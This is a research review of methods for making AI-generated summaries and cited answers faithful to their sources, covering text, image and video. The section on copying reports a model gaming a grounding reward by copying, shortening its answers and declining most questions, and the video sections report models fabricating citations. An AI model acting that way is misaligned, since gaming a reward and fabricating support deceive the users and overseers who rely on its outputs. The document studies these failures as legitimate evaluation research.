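Here x is the document, y₁…yₜ is the summary up to and including the candidate token, and l is the number of further tokens in the trial completion. The function h is BS-Fact, and w sets its weight. The maximum matters only if the model generates several completions per token. Wan and colleagues used a single greedy completion that ran to the end of the summary and tried only the five most probable tokens at each step.

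In their example, "World" is the model's most probable next word, but it leads to a summary with a hallucination, while the less probable "British" leads to a faithful one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "World" has a probability of 0.5 and its completion a BS-Fact of 0.88, while "British" has 0.2 and 0.91. With a weight of 55, which worked best on XSum, "World" scores −0.69 + 48.40 = 47.71 and "British" scores higher, at −1.61 + 50.05 = 48.44. The weight has to be this large because BS-Fact varies so little.

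The automatic scores improved, but ranking selects summaries by all four faithfulness metrics, so it would improve the scores even if the summaries were no better. Lookahead optimizes only BS-Fact, so the fall in the DAE error rate on XSum, to 50.0%, is somewhat more convincing. Three people rated each summary, and the table gives the percentages of summaries that most of the three rated as free of errors or as having a major error.

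| Decoding | XSum, no error | XSum, major error | CNN/DailyMail, no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 32.0 | 55.0 | 81.5 |
| Greedy | 45.0 | 43.0 | 92.5 |
| Beam search | 43.5 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Beam search with ranking | 49.5 | 36.5 | 98.5 |
| Beam search with lookahead | 56.5 | 31.5 | 98.5 |

Out of 200 summaries on XSum, lookahead produced 26 more without errors than plain beam search did. Ranking produced 12 more than beam search, which could partly be chance. On CNN/DailyMail, beam search left almost no room for improvement, and each method beat it by one summary. Combining lookahead with ranking further lowered the error rate measured by DAE on XSum, to 41.0%, but nobody rated those summaries by hand.

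A summarizer could avoid errors by saying less, so the researchers also asked people to pick the most and least informative of the five summaries of each article. Lookahead came first on both datasets, with a net score of 17.7 on XSum and 31.0 on CNN/DailyMail, where 100 would mean that every judge always picked it as the most informative. Beam search scored 1.8 and 8.5. The judges didn't agree much about informativeness, but there is no sign that lookahead made the summaries less informative. It did make them less abstractive. On the XSum sample, abstractiveness fell by 7% relative to beam search while the share of error-free summaries rose by 30%, so some of the gain may come from copying from the articles.

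### Making it faster

Lookahead is slow because the model generates a full ending for every candidate token and discards most of these endings. It took 3.00 seconds per XSum summary, compared with 0.77 for ranking and 0.39 for greedy decoding.

Wan and colleagues reduced the cost through distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher was BART-large with lookahead, and it wrote summaries of the training articles. The student was another BART-large, which learned from these summaries and the human-written references with equal weight. It then needed only greedy decoding, at 0.49 seconds per summary. DAE's error rate was 65.4% for an ordinary model with greedy decoding, 52.5% for the teacher and 58.0% for the student, so the student kept a little over half of the gain. (The teacher's scores differ slightly from those of lookahead in the main experiment, so the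 student's results are comparable only with these.)

A student can also become the teacher for the next round. Five rounds brought the error rate from 56.3% down to 45.9%, but ROUGE-L fell from 36.5 to 33.6. The first teacher seems to have ranked its candidates by BS-Fact alone. Without human ratings of the students, it's hard to tell how much of the later improvement is real and how much comes from repeatedly training on text that BS-Fact favours.

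### Scoring the beginning instead of a guessed ending

In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), including Wan and Bansal, found a flaw in Wan and Bansal's own lookahead method. Lookahead scores a whole trial summary, so a low score doesn't show whether the error is in the part already written or only in the guessed ending. In the ferry story, "Mayor Ana Ruiz" is a sound beginning, but if the model happens to complete it as "Mayor Ana Ruiz called the pay offer too low", lookahead penalizes the mayor's name for an error the model might never make.

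Scoring the unfinished text directly would avoid this, but ordinary metrics are designed for complete summaries. When the 2023 paper tried direct scoring with BS-Fact and greedy decoding, the error rate on XSum, as measured by DAE, fell only from 65.4% to 64.1%, while lookahead reduced it to 60.5%.

Harary and colleagues therefore trained MiniTruePrefixes, an entailment model with about a billion parameters, to judge the beginnings of summaries. They count a beginning as supported if some sensible ending would turn it into a text that the source supports. For training data, they used summaries in which GPT-4 had marked, or deliberately inserted, an unsupported phrase. They labeled beginnings as supported if they stopped before the phrase and unsupported if they contained all of it. On beginnings of machine-written summaries with human labels, the model detected unsupported ones with an F1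 score (which combines missed errors and false alarms) of 47.6 out of 100, compared with 33.3 for a version of MiniCheck. Its score was only 27.0 over roughly the first third of a sentence.

During decoding, the program appends each likely next token to the text so far, and MiniTruePrefixes estimates the probability pᵢ that the source supports the result. If pᵢ is below 0.5, the program lowers the token's logit ℓᵢ, the raw score that the summarizer converts into a probability:

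ℓᵢ ← ℓᵢ + λ · log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

With λ = 5, which worked best, a token with pᵢ = 0.2 loses 6.9 points from its score, making it about a thousand times less likely relative to the other tokens. At pᵢ = 0.45, the reduction is less than threefold. Tokens with pᵢ of 0.5 or above keep their scores, because rewarding well-supported tokens had made the summaries visibly worse.

The table shows results on XSum for Llama models of three sizes. The MiniCheck column gives the average percentage of summary sentences that a larger MiniCheck model accepted.

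| Model and decoding | MiniCheck | Seconds per summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, plain | 66.7 | 1.74 |
| 1B, lookahead | 70.9 | 114.1 |
| 1B, prefix scoring | 74.8 | 4.84 |
| 3B, plain | 76.2 | 3.10 |
| 3B, prefix scoring | 82.4 | 5.43 |
| 8B, plain | 81.5 | 5.30 |
| 8B, prefix scoring | 87.0 | 7.23 |

Prefix scoring gained almost twice as much as lookahead on the smallest model and was more than 20 times faster. With prefix scoring, the 3B model matched the plain 8B model at about the same speed. But all of these judgments are automatic, and when GPT-4.1 graded the 1B summaries from 1 to 5, prefix scoring was only slightly ahead of lookahead (3.13 to 3.03).

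A further test supports the diagnosis of lookahead's problem. The lookahead runs used an ordinary entailment model, trained on complete texts. When the researchers applied the same model to the beginnings alone, the 1B summarizer scored 72.4, better than with lookahead. But the 8B summarizer scored 79.7, below plain decoding, so a strong summarizer does seem to need a scorer trained on beginnings.

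The scorer can also reject things that the source implies. One XSum article says that a goalkeeper, Pidgeley, "had been playing" for Leatherhead and could soon make his "Rovers debut" (for Forest Green Rovers). Plain decoding produced a summary saying that he currently plays for Forest Green. The article clearly implies that he has joined the club, but Harary and colleagues list the claim as a hallucination that their method avoids. Their method's summary calls him a "Leatherhead player", which is out of date. In their error analysis, 13 of 30 supported beginnings that MiniTruePrefixes wrongly rejected required an inference from the source.

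### Correcting a finished summary

Lookahead and prefix scoring both need the model's token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Users of such models can still have the finished summary revised. *MAMM-REFINE* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this in three steps, using GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In the detection step, both models judge whether the source supports each sentence, read each other's answers and reasons, and answer again until they agree or reach ten rounds. Two copies of Claude then each describe what is wrong with a flagged sentence and suggest a fix, and vote on the better critique. Finally, two copies of GPT-4o each rewrite the summary and vote on the better version. For the ferry summary, a good critique would point to "over pensions", note that the document gives no reason for the strike, and suggest deleting the phrase.

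The researchers chose this arrangement by testing each step separately on summaries with human labels. Using two different models improved detection. On MeetingBank, a set of meeting transcripts, GPT-4o alone had a balanced accuracy of 76.5%, Claude alone 77.7% and the pair 80.2%, while two copies of the same model did no better than one. Discussion between the models helped little on the hard cases. They agreed from the start on 751 of 813 sentences and settled another 50 after one round, but their accuracy on those 50 was 52.7%, about the same as guessing.

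Two copies of Claude revised summaries better when they voted than when they kept rewriting their drafts in response to each other, with average MiniCheck scores of 82.5 and 79.1, respectively. GPT-4o did about equally well either way, and voting takes less compute.

The full procedure raised MiniCheck scores from 74.4 to 82.4 on MediaSum, a dataset of media interviews, and from 82.1 to 87.4 on MeetingBank. Most of the gain came from the three steps rather than the collaboration, since a single GPT-4o that carried out all three reached 79.2 and 86.6. Simply asking GPT-4o to fix any inconsistencies lowered the MeetingBank score to 76.9.

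There is little evidence that the collaboration itself helps. GPT-4's ratings of the final summaries, on a scale of 1 to 5, were no higher than its ratings of the single GPT-4o's summaries on either dataset. MiniCheck is also an unreliable metric here, since it reached only 69.8% balanced accuracy in the MeetingBank detection test, well below the detectors it was used to evaluate. Wan and colleagues had people rate 25 of the revised summaries to check GPT-4's ratings, but did not have people compare the summaries before and after revision.

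*GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) makes a summary easier to check by recording how the model built it. GPT-4o writes a short program that paraphrases, shortens, merges or copies particular source sentences, so a reader can trace each sentence of the summary to its sources. On summaries of several news articles, using this method instead of having GPT-4o write the text and citations together raised an automatic score for how well the cited sentences supported the text from 55.2 to 90.0, but lowered ROUGE-L from 20.0 to 19.3.

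## Measuring and improving summaries of text with images

The methods covered so far compare a summary with text, but many sources also include pictures. Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Evaluating and Improving Factuality in Multimodal Abstractive Summarization*, give the example of a how-to step about trimming nails. The picture shows the main point of the step, which is to find where the nail separates from the quick, the living tissue underneath. A summary that mentions only cutting the nail fits the document, so it passes a text-only metric, but it doesn't match the picture.

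Their metric, CLIPBERTScore, scores a summary against the images and the document separately and takes a weighted average:

CLIPBERTScore = α · CLIP-S + (1 − α) · BERT-S

CLIP-S covers the images. It relies on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. For images v₁ … vₘ and summary sentences t₁ … tₙ, CLIP-S is the average similarity over all pairs:

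CLIP-S = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(vᵢ, tⱼ)

An image that fits one sentence perfectly can still have a low average score if the other sentences are about something else. BERT-S, which compares the summary with the document, is a version of BS-Fact. BS-Fact averages the best-match similarity between summary and document tokens, and BERT-S computes this using vectors from a language model fine-tuned to judge entailment.

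The researchers set α to 0.25, which agreed best with human judgments on a small validation set. In an invented example, one summary of the nail step has a CLIP-S of 0.20 and a BERT-S of 0.90, while another, which mentions the quick, has 0.30 and 0.88. The first ranks higher on BERT-S alone. CLIPBERTScore gives the first 0.05 + 0.675 = 0.725 and the second 0.075 + 0.66 = 0.735, so including the image score ranks the second higher.

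### Agreement with human judgments

Nobody had collected human judgments of faithfulness for summaries of text with images, so Wan and Bansal built a benchmark called MuFaME. They split illustrated how-to articles from WikiHow into steps, each with a picture and a paragraph. The first sentence of the paragraph is the reference summary, and the rest is the document. The test set has 193 steps with five summaries each: the reference and the outputs of four models, two of which used the pictures. Three crowd workers judged each summary against the text and the picture separately, and the majority decided. In the combined judgment, a summary counts as faithful only if it is faithful to both. The workers' agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

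The table gives Pearson correlations with these judgments.

| Metric | Document | Image | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 0.50 | – | 0.38 |
| BERT-S | 0.58 | – | 0.43 |
| CLIP-S | – | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| CLIPBERTScore | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| BERT-S with a trained image component | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The last row replaces CLIP-S with a network trained on WikiHow pictures and summaries. CLIPBERTScore does equally well on the combined judgment without that training. Adding the image to BERT-S raises the correlation from 0.43 to 0.47 (from 18% to 22% of shared variation), so the metric is still far from matching human judgment. When the researchers gave half credit to summaries that were faithful to only one source, the gain shrank to 0.02. In the image column, CLIP-S alone reaches only 0.22, but the combination reaches 0.42. BERT-S probably accounts for much of that agreement even though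 it doesn't use the image, perhaps because a nonsensical summary is unfaithful to both sources.

The combined judgment is very strict because workers were told to reject a claim if it added anything the picture didn't convey. One sample paragraph is about cheap hotel rooms near Niagara Falls in winter, and its picture is labeled "November-March". The label doesn't include prices, but the paragraph fully supports the summary "Plan a trip during the winter months for cheap hotel fares", and that alone should be enough to make the summary faithful.

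In *Fine-grained and Explainable Factuality Evaluation for Multimodal Summarization*, Zhang, Zuo and Jing (2024) present a metric that uses GPT-4 to turn a summary into questions and answer them from the document, while a vision model answers them from the image. A "yes" from either model counts as support. They compared their metric with CLIPBERTScore on 200 summaries from each of two datasets. On product descriptions, CLIPBERTScore had a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings, against 0.63 for ordinary BERTScore, which ignores the image. On MMSS, which pairs news sentences with pictures from the web, the correlations were 0.42 for CLIPBERTScore and 0.45 for BERTScore, so including the image slightly lowered the correlation.

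The question-based metric reached 0.88 and 0.51, but on MMSS it also did better with the document alone, at 0.63. Web pictures probably confirm few of the details in a news headline. Zhang and colleagues also point out that CLIP is bad at counting objects and working out how they relate to one another.

Wan and Bansal also tested the metrics on WikiHowFact, where a metric must pick the correct summary of a step from four choices. When the three wrong choices were random, BERT-S was right 86.2% of the time and CLIPBERTScore 95.5%. When the wrong choices came from steps with similar pictures, BERT-S fell to 82.0% and CLIPBERTScore to 85.1%. A metric can do well on this test just by matching the topic, because the wrong summaries belong to other steps. A text-only version of CLIP's score beat BERT-S in all three versions of the test, yet its correlation with human judgments of faithfulness to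 the document was only 0.19, compared with 0.58 for BERT-S.

Asking a model that accepts images to judge the summary hasn't solved the problem either. *MDSEval* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) collected human judgments of summaries of 198 chats with shared pictures. The model judges had to label each summary as faithful, unfaithful to the text, unfaithful to the image, or unfaithful to both. All scored below 30% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. They included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which are now old, so current models may do better.

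### Guiding and rewarding a summarizer

A summarizer that receives text and images can learn to ignore the images, because the usual training loss measures only how well it predicts the reference text. One existing remedy also trains the model to predict which images are important, labeling them by the ROUGE score between each image's caption and the reference summary. Wan and Bansal chose the images with CLIPBERTScore instead and tested this on MSMO, a set of CNN/DailyMail articles with their pictures. Factual consistency improved slightly, with the error rate measured by DAE falling from 6.31 to 5.71 and FactCC rising from 87.60 to 88.47, while ROUGE-L fell from 30.42 to 30.27.

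Their second use of the metric had a larger effect. In self-critical sequence training, the model writes two summaries of the same source, one by sampling (yˢ) and one by greedy decoding (ŷ). The loss compares their rewards:

ℓ = −(r(yˢ) − r(ŷ)) Σₜ log P(yₜˢ | y₁ˢ … yₜ₋₁ˢ, d, v)

Here r is the reward, d the document and v the images, and the sum is the log probability of the sampled summary. Lowering the loss makes the sampled summary more probable if it earns a higher reward than the greedy one, and less probable if it earns a lower reward. Suppose greedy decoding produces the first nail summary above and sampling produces the second. The second scores 0.01 higher, so training makes the model slightly more likely to produce it.

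The reward alternates between CLIPBERTScore and ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of consecutive words, so that the summaries stay informative. Training also includes the usual loss, with a weight of 0.002.

On MMSS, this training cut DAE's error rate from 12.20 to 6.60 and raised FactCC from 66.75 to 71.60, with ROUGE-L almost unchanged. When crowd workers judged the summaries of 100 articles, the share of favourable judgments rose from 88.67% to 95.00% for the document and from 52.67% to 55.00% for the image. Both gains are statistically significant, but the image gain is only seven more favourable judgments out of 300. The larger gain for the document is expected, since the metric gives the document three-quarters of the weight.

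The paper also reports a "combined" score that rose from 70.67 to 75.00. This score is the average of the two percentages, whereas the combined judgment in MuFaME required a summary to be faithful to both sources. The share of judgments that were favourable on both counts must be between 41% and 53% before training and between 50% and 55% after it. Those ranges overlap, so the share may not have risen.

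### When a reward favours copying

BERT-S favours copying, because a copied word has a near-perfect match in the document. Wan and Bansal also chose their training settings by BERTScore and ROUGE-2, so the rise in BERTScore is weak evidence of greater faithfulness. The gains on FactCC, DAE and QuestEval are better evidence, since none of these was part of the reward. But Ladhak and colleagues had found that FactCC and DAE also favour copied text. On MSMO, the reward lowered the DAE error rate from 5.71 to 0.61, and heavy copying could explain a drop that large. The paper doesn't report how much of the summaries was copied. The human ratings can't rule out heavy copying either, because a copied sentence is usually faithful.

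In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from text passages, rewarding it for the share of its sentences that a checker accepted. The reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9, but a score for containing the right answer fell from 45.5 to 27.6. The share of copied words rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. When they added a penalty for copying, the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

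It worked better to reward only supported sentences that the model had written itself and that added information beyond the question. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, this lowered the error rate of the model's own sentences by a median of 38%, according to a judge that was not used in training.

Wan and Bansal's summaries can't have shrunk this much, because their ROUGE scores held steady. ROUGE gives less protection against copying, especially on news stories whose reference summaries reuse the article's wording. Ye and colleagues train on pairs of summaries and drop the pairs on which several metrics disagree. This should keep a model from exploiting the quirks of one metric, but it can't help if all the metrics give copied text higher scores.

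Wan and Bansal list other limits of their work. It covers only English text and still images, not video or audio, and CLIPScore and BERTScore reflect biases in the data used to train their underlying models.

### Citing the right moment in a video

Bansal and Wan's group turned to video and audio in February 2026 with a benchmark called MuRGAt. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a model a video and a multiple-choice question. The model must explain its answer and cite a moment, such as "(visual, 0:06)", for every claim that can be checked by watching or listening. Although the task is question answering, it tests whether the source supports what the model writes, as in summarization.

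The scoring has three steps. A language model first picks out the sentences that describe something observable and sets aside pure reasoning, such as "therefore, option A is correct". Next, it splits the sentences that have citations into atomic facts. A model that can process video and audio then checks each fact against the cited moments. Coverage is the share of observable sentences with at least one citation. Recall is the share of facts that the cited moments fully support, and precision is the share of citations that are relevant to their facts. Attribution is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the final score is:

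MuRGAt-Score = Coverage × Attribution

On 80 answers that people had also scored, the automatic score correlated with the human score at 0.86. A single grade from 1 to 5 by Gemini 3 Pro correlated at only 0.35. As with ACUEval, splitting the text into small facts made a large difference.

The table shows results on WorldSense, which tests understanding of everyday scenes and sounds, and Video-MMMU, which uses educational videos and requires more reasoning. Each row covers 100 questions.

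| Model and dataset | Correct answers | Coverage | Attribution | MuRGAt-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, WorldSense | 66.2 | 95.9 | 66.5 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, WorldSense | 70.0 | 78.3 | 64.9 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Video-MMMU | 86.0 | 88.2 | 64.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Video-MMMU | 86.0 | 63.4 | 67.3 | 41.8 |

On Video-MMMU, Pro and Flash answered equally well, but Pro's MuRGAt-Score was 15 points lower. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models often answer from memory and invent the supporting citations. The breakdown suggests a simpler explanation for this gap, that Pro left more claims uncited. The citations it did give were slightly better than Flash's.

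Models still often give correct answers with false citations. On ten Video-MMMU questions that people checked by hand, the cited moments fully supported only 24.8% of Gemini 3 Pro's facts. The automatic checker put this figure at 71.3% on the 100 other questions, so either the ten were unusually hard or the checker is too lenient. Some errors are slight, as when Gemini 3 Pro correctly quoted a singer introducing a song but cited only 0:06, although the words ran into the next second. Other citations are invented, such as the 31.6% of Qwen3-VL-Thinking's citations on Video-MMMU that were to the audio, which the model can't process.

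Adding citations in a second pass, after the model had written its answer, raised Pro's score on WorldSense from 51.7 to 65.2 but lowered Flash's score on Video-MMMU from 56.9 to 44.1. In one answer about an electrical circuit, the original citation pointed to the moment when an oscilloscope shows the current. The second pass added citations to unrelated moments, including an introductory frame.

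Unsupported claims also appear in a working search product. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, checked 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. Three language models acting as judges found between 3.7% and 18.7% of the claims unsupported. Most of the unsupported claims added precise details that were not in the video or overstated its content, and few contradicted it. The judges saw only transcripts and other text about the videos, so they may have rejected claims that the pictures supported.

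A vision model may not be able to catch such errors by checking the image again. In *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering*, Kumar (2026) asked one whether cited frames supported 40 claims, some of them fabricated, and it rejected none. Kumar also had the model describe the frame without seeing the claim, then used a small entailment model to compare the description with the claim. This method caught 79% of the fabricated claims in a test with misleading questions and rejected no true claims on ordinary ones.

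Improving citations can make answers less accurate. Wan and colleagues adapted the idea behind GenerationPrograms to video. The model writes a short program that finds relevant moments, describes each one and then answers from the descriptions alone. With Gemini 3 Flash on WorldSense, four versions of this method raised the MuRGAt-Score by an average of 9.6 points but lowered the share of correct answers by 7.4 points. The version with the highest MuRGAt-Score, 76.4, answered 60.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 66.2% for ordinary answers with citations. Part of the drop is probably because the last step can't recover anything the descriptions left out.

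Simply asking Gemini 3 Pro for citations barely changed its accuracy, which went from 71.4% to 70.0% on WorldSense and from 85.3% to 86.0% on Video-MMMU. These differences are too small to mean much with 100 questions. On WorldSense, more reasoning before the answer raised Pro's MuRGAt-Score from 45.6 to 51.7, mainly because Pro cited more of its claims, but lowered Flash's from 69.7 to 64.4.
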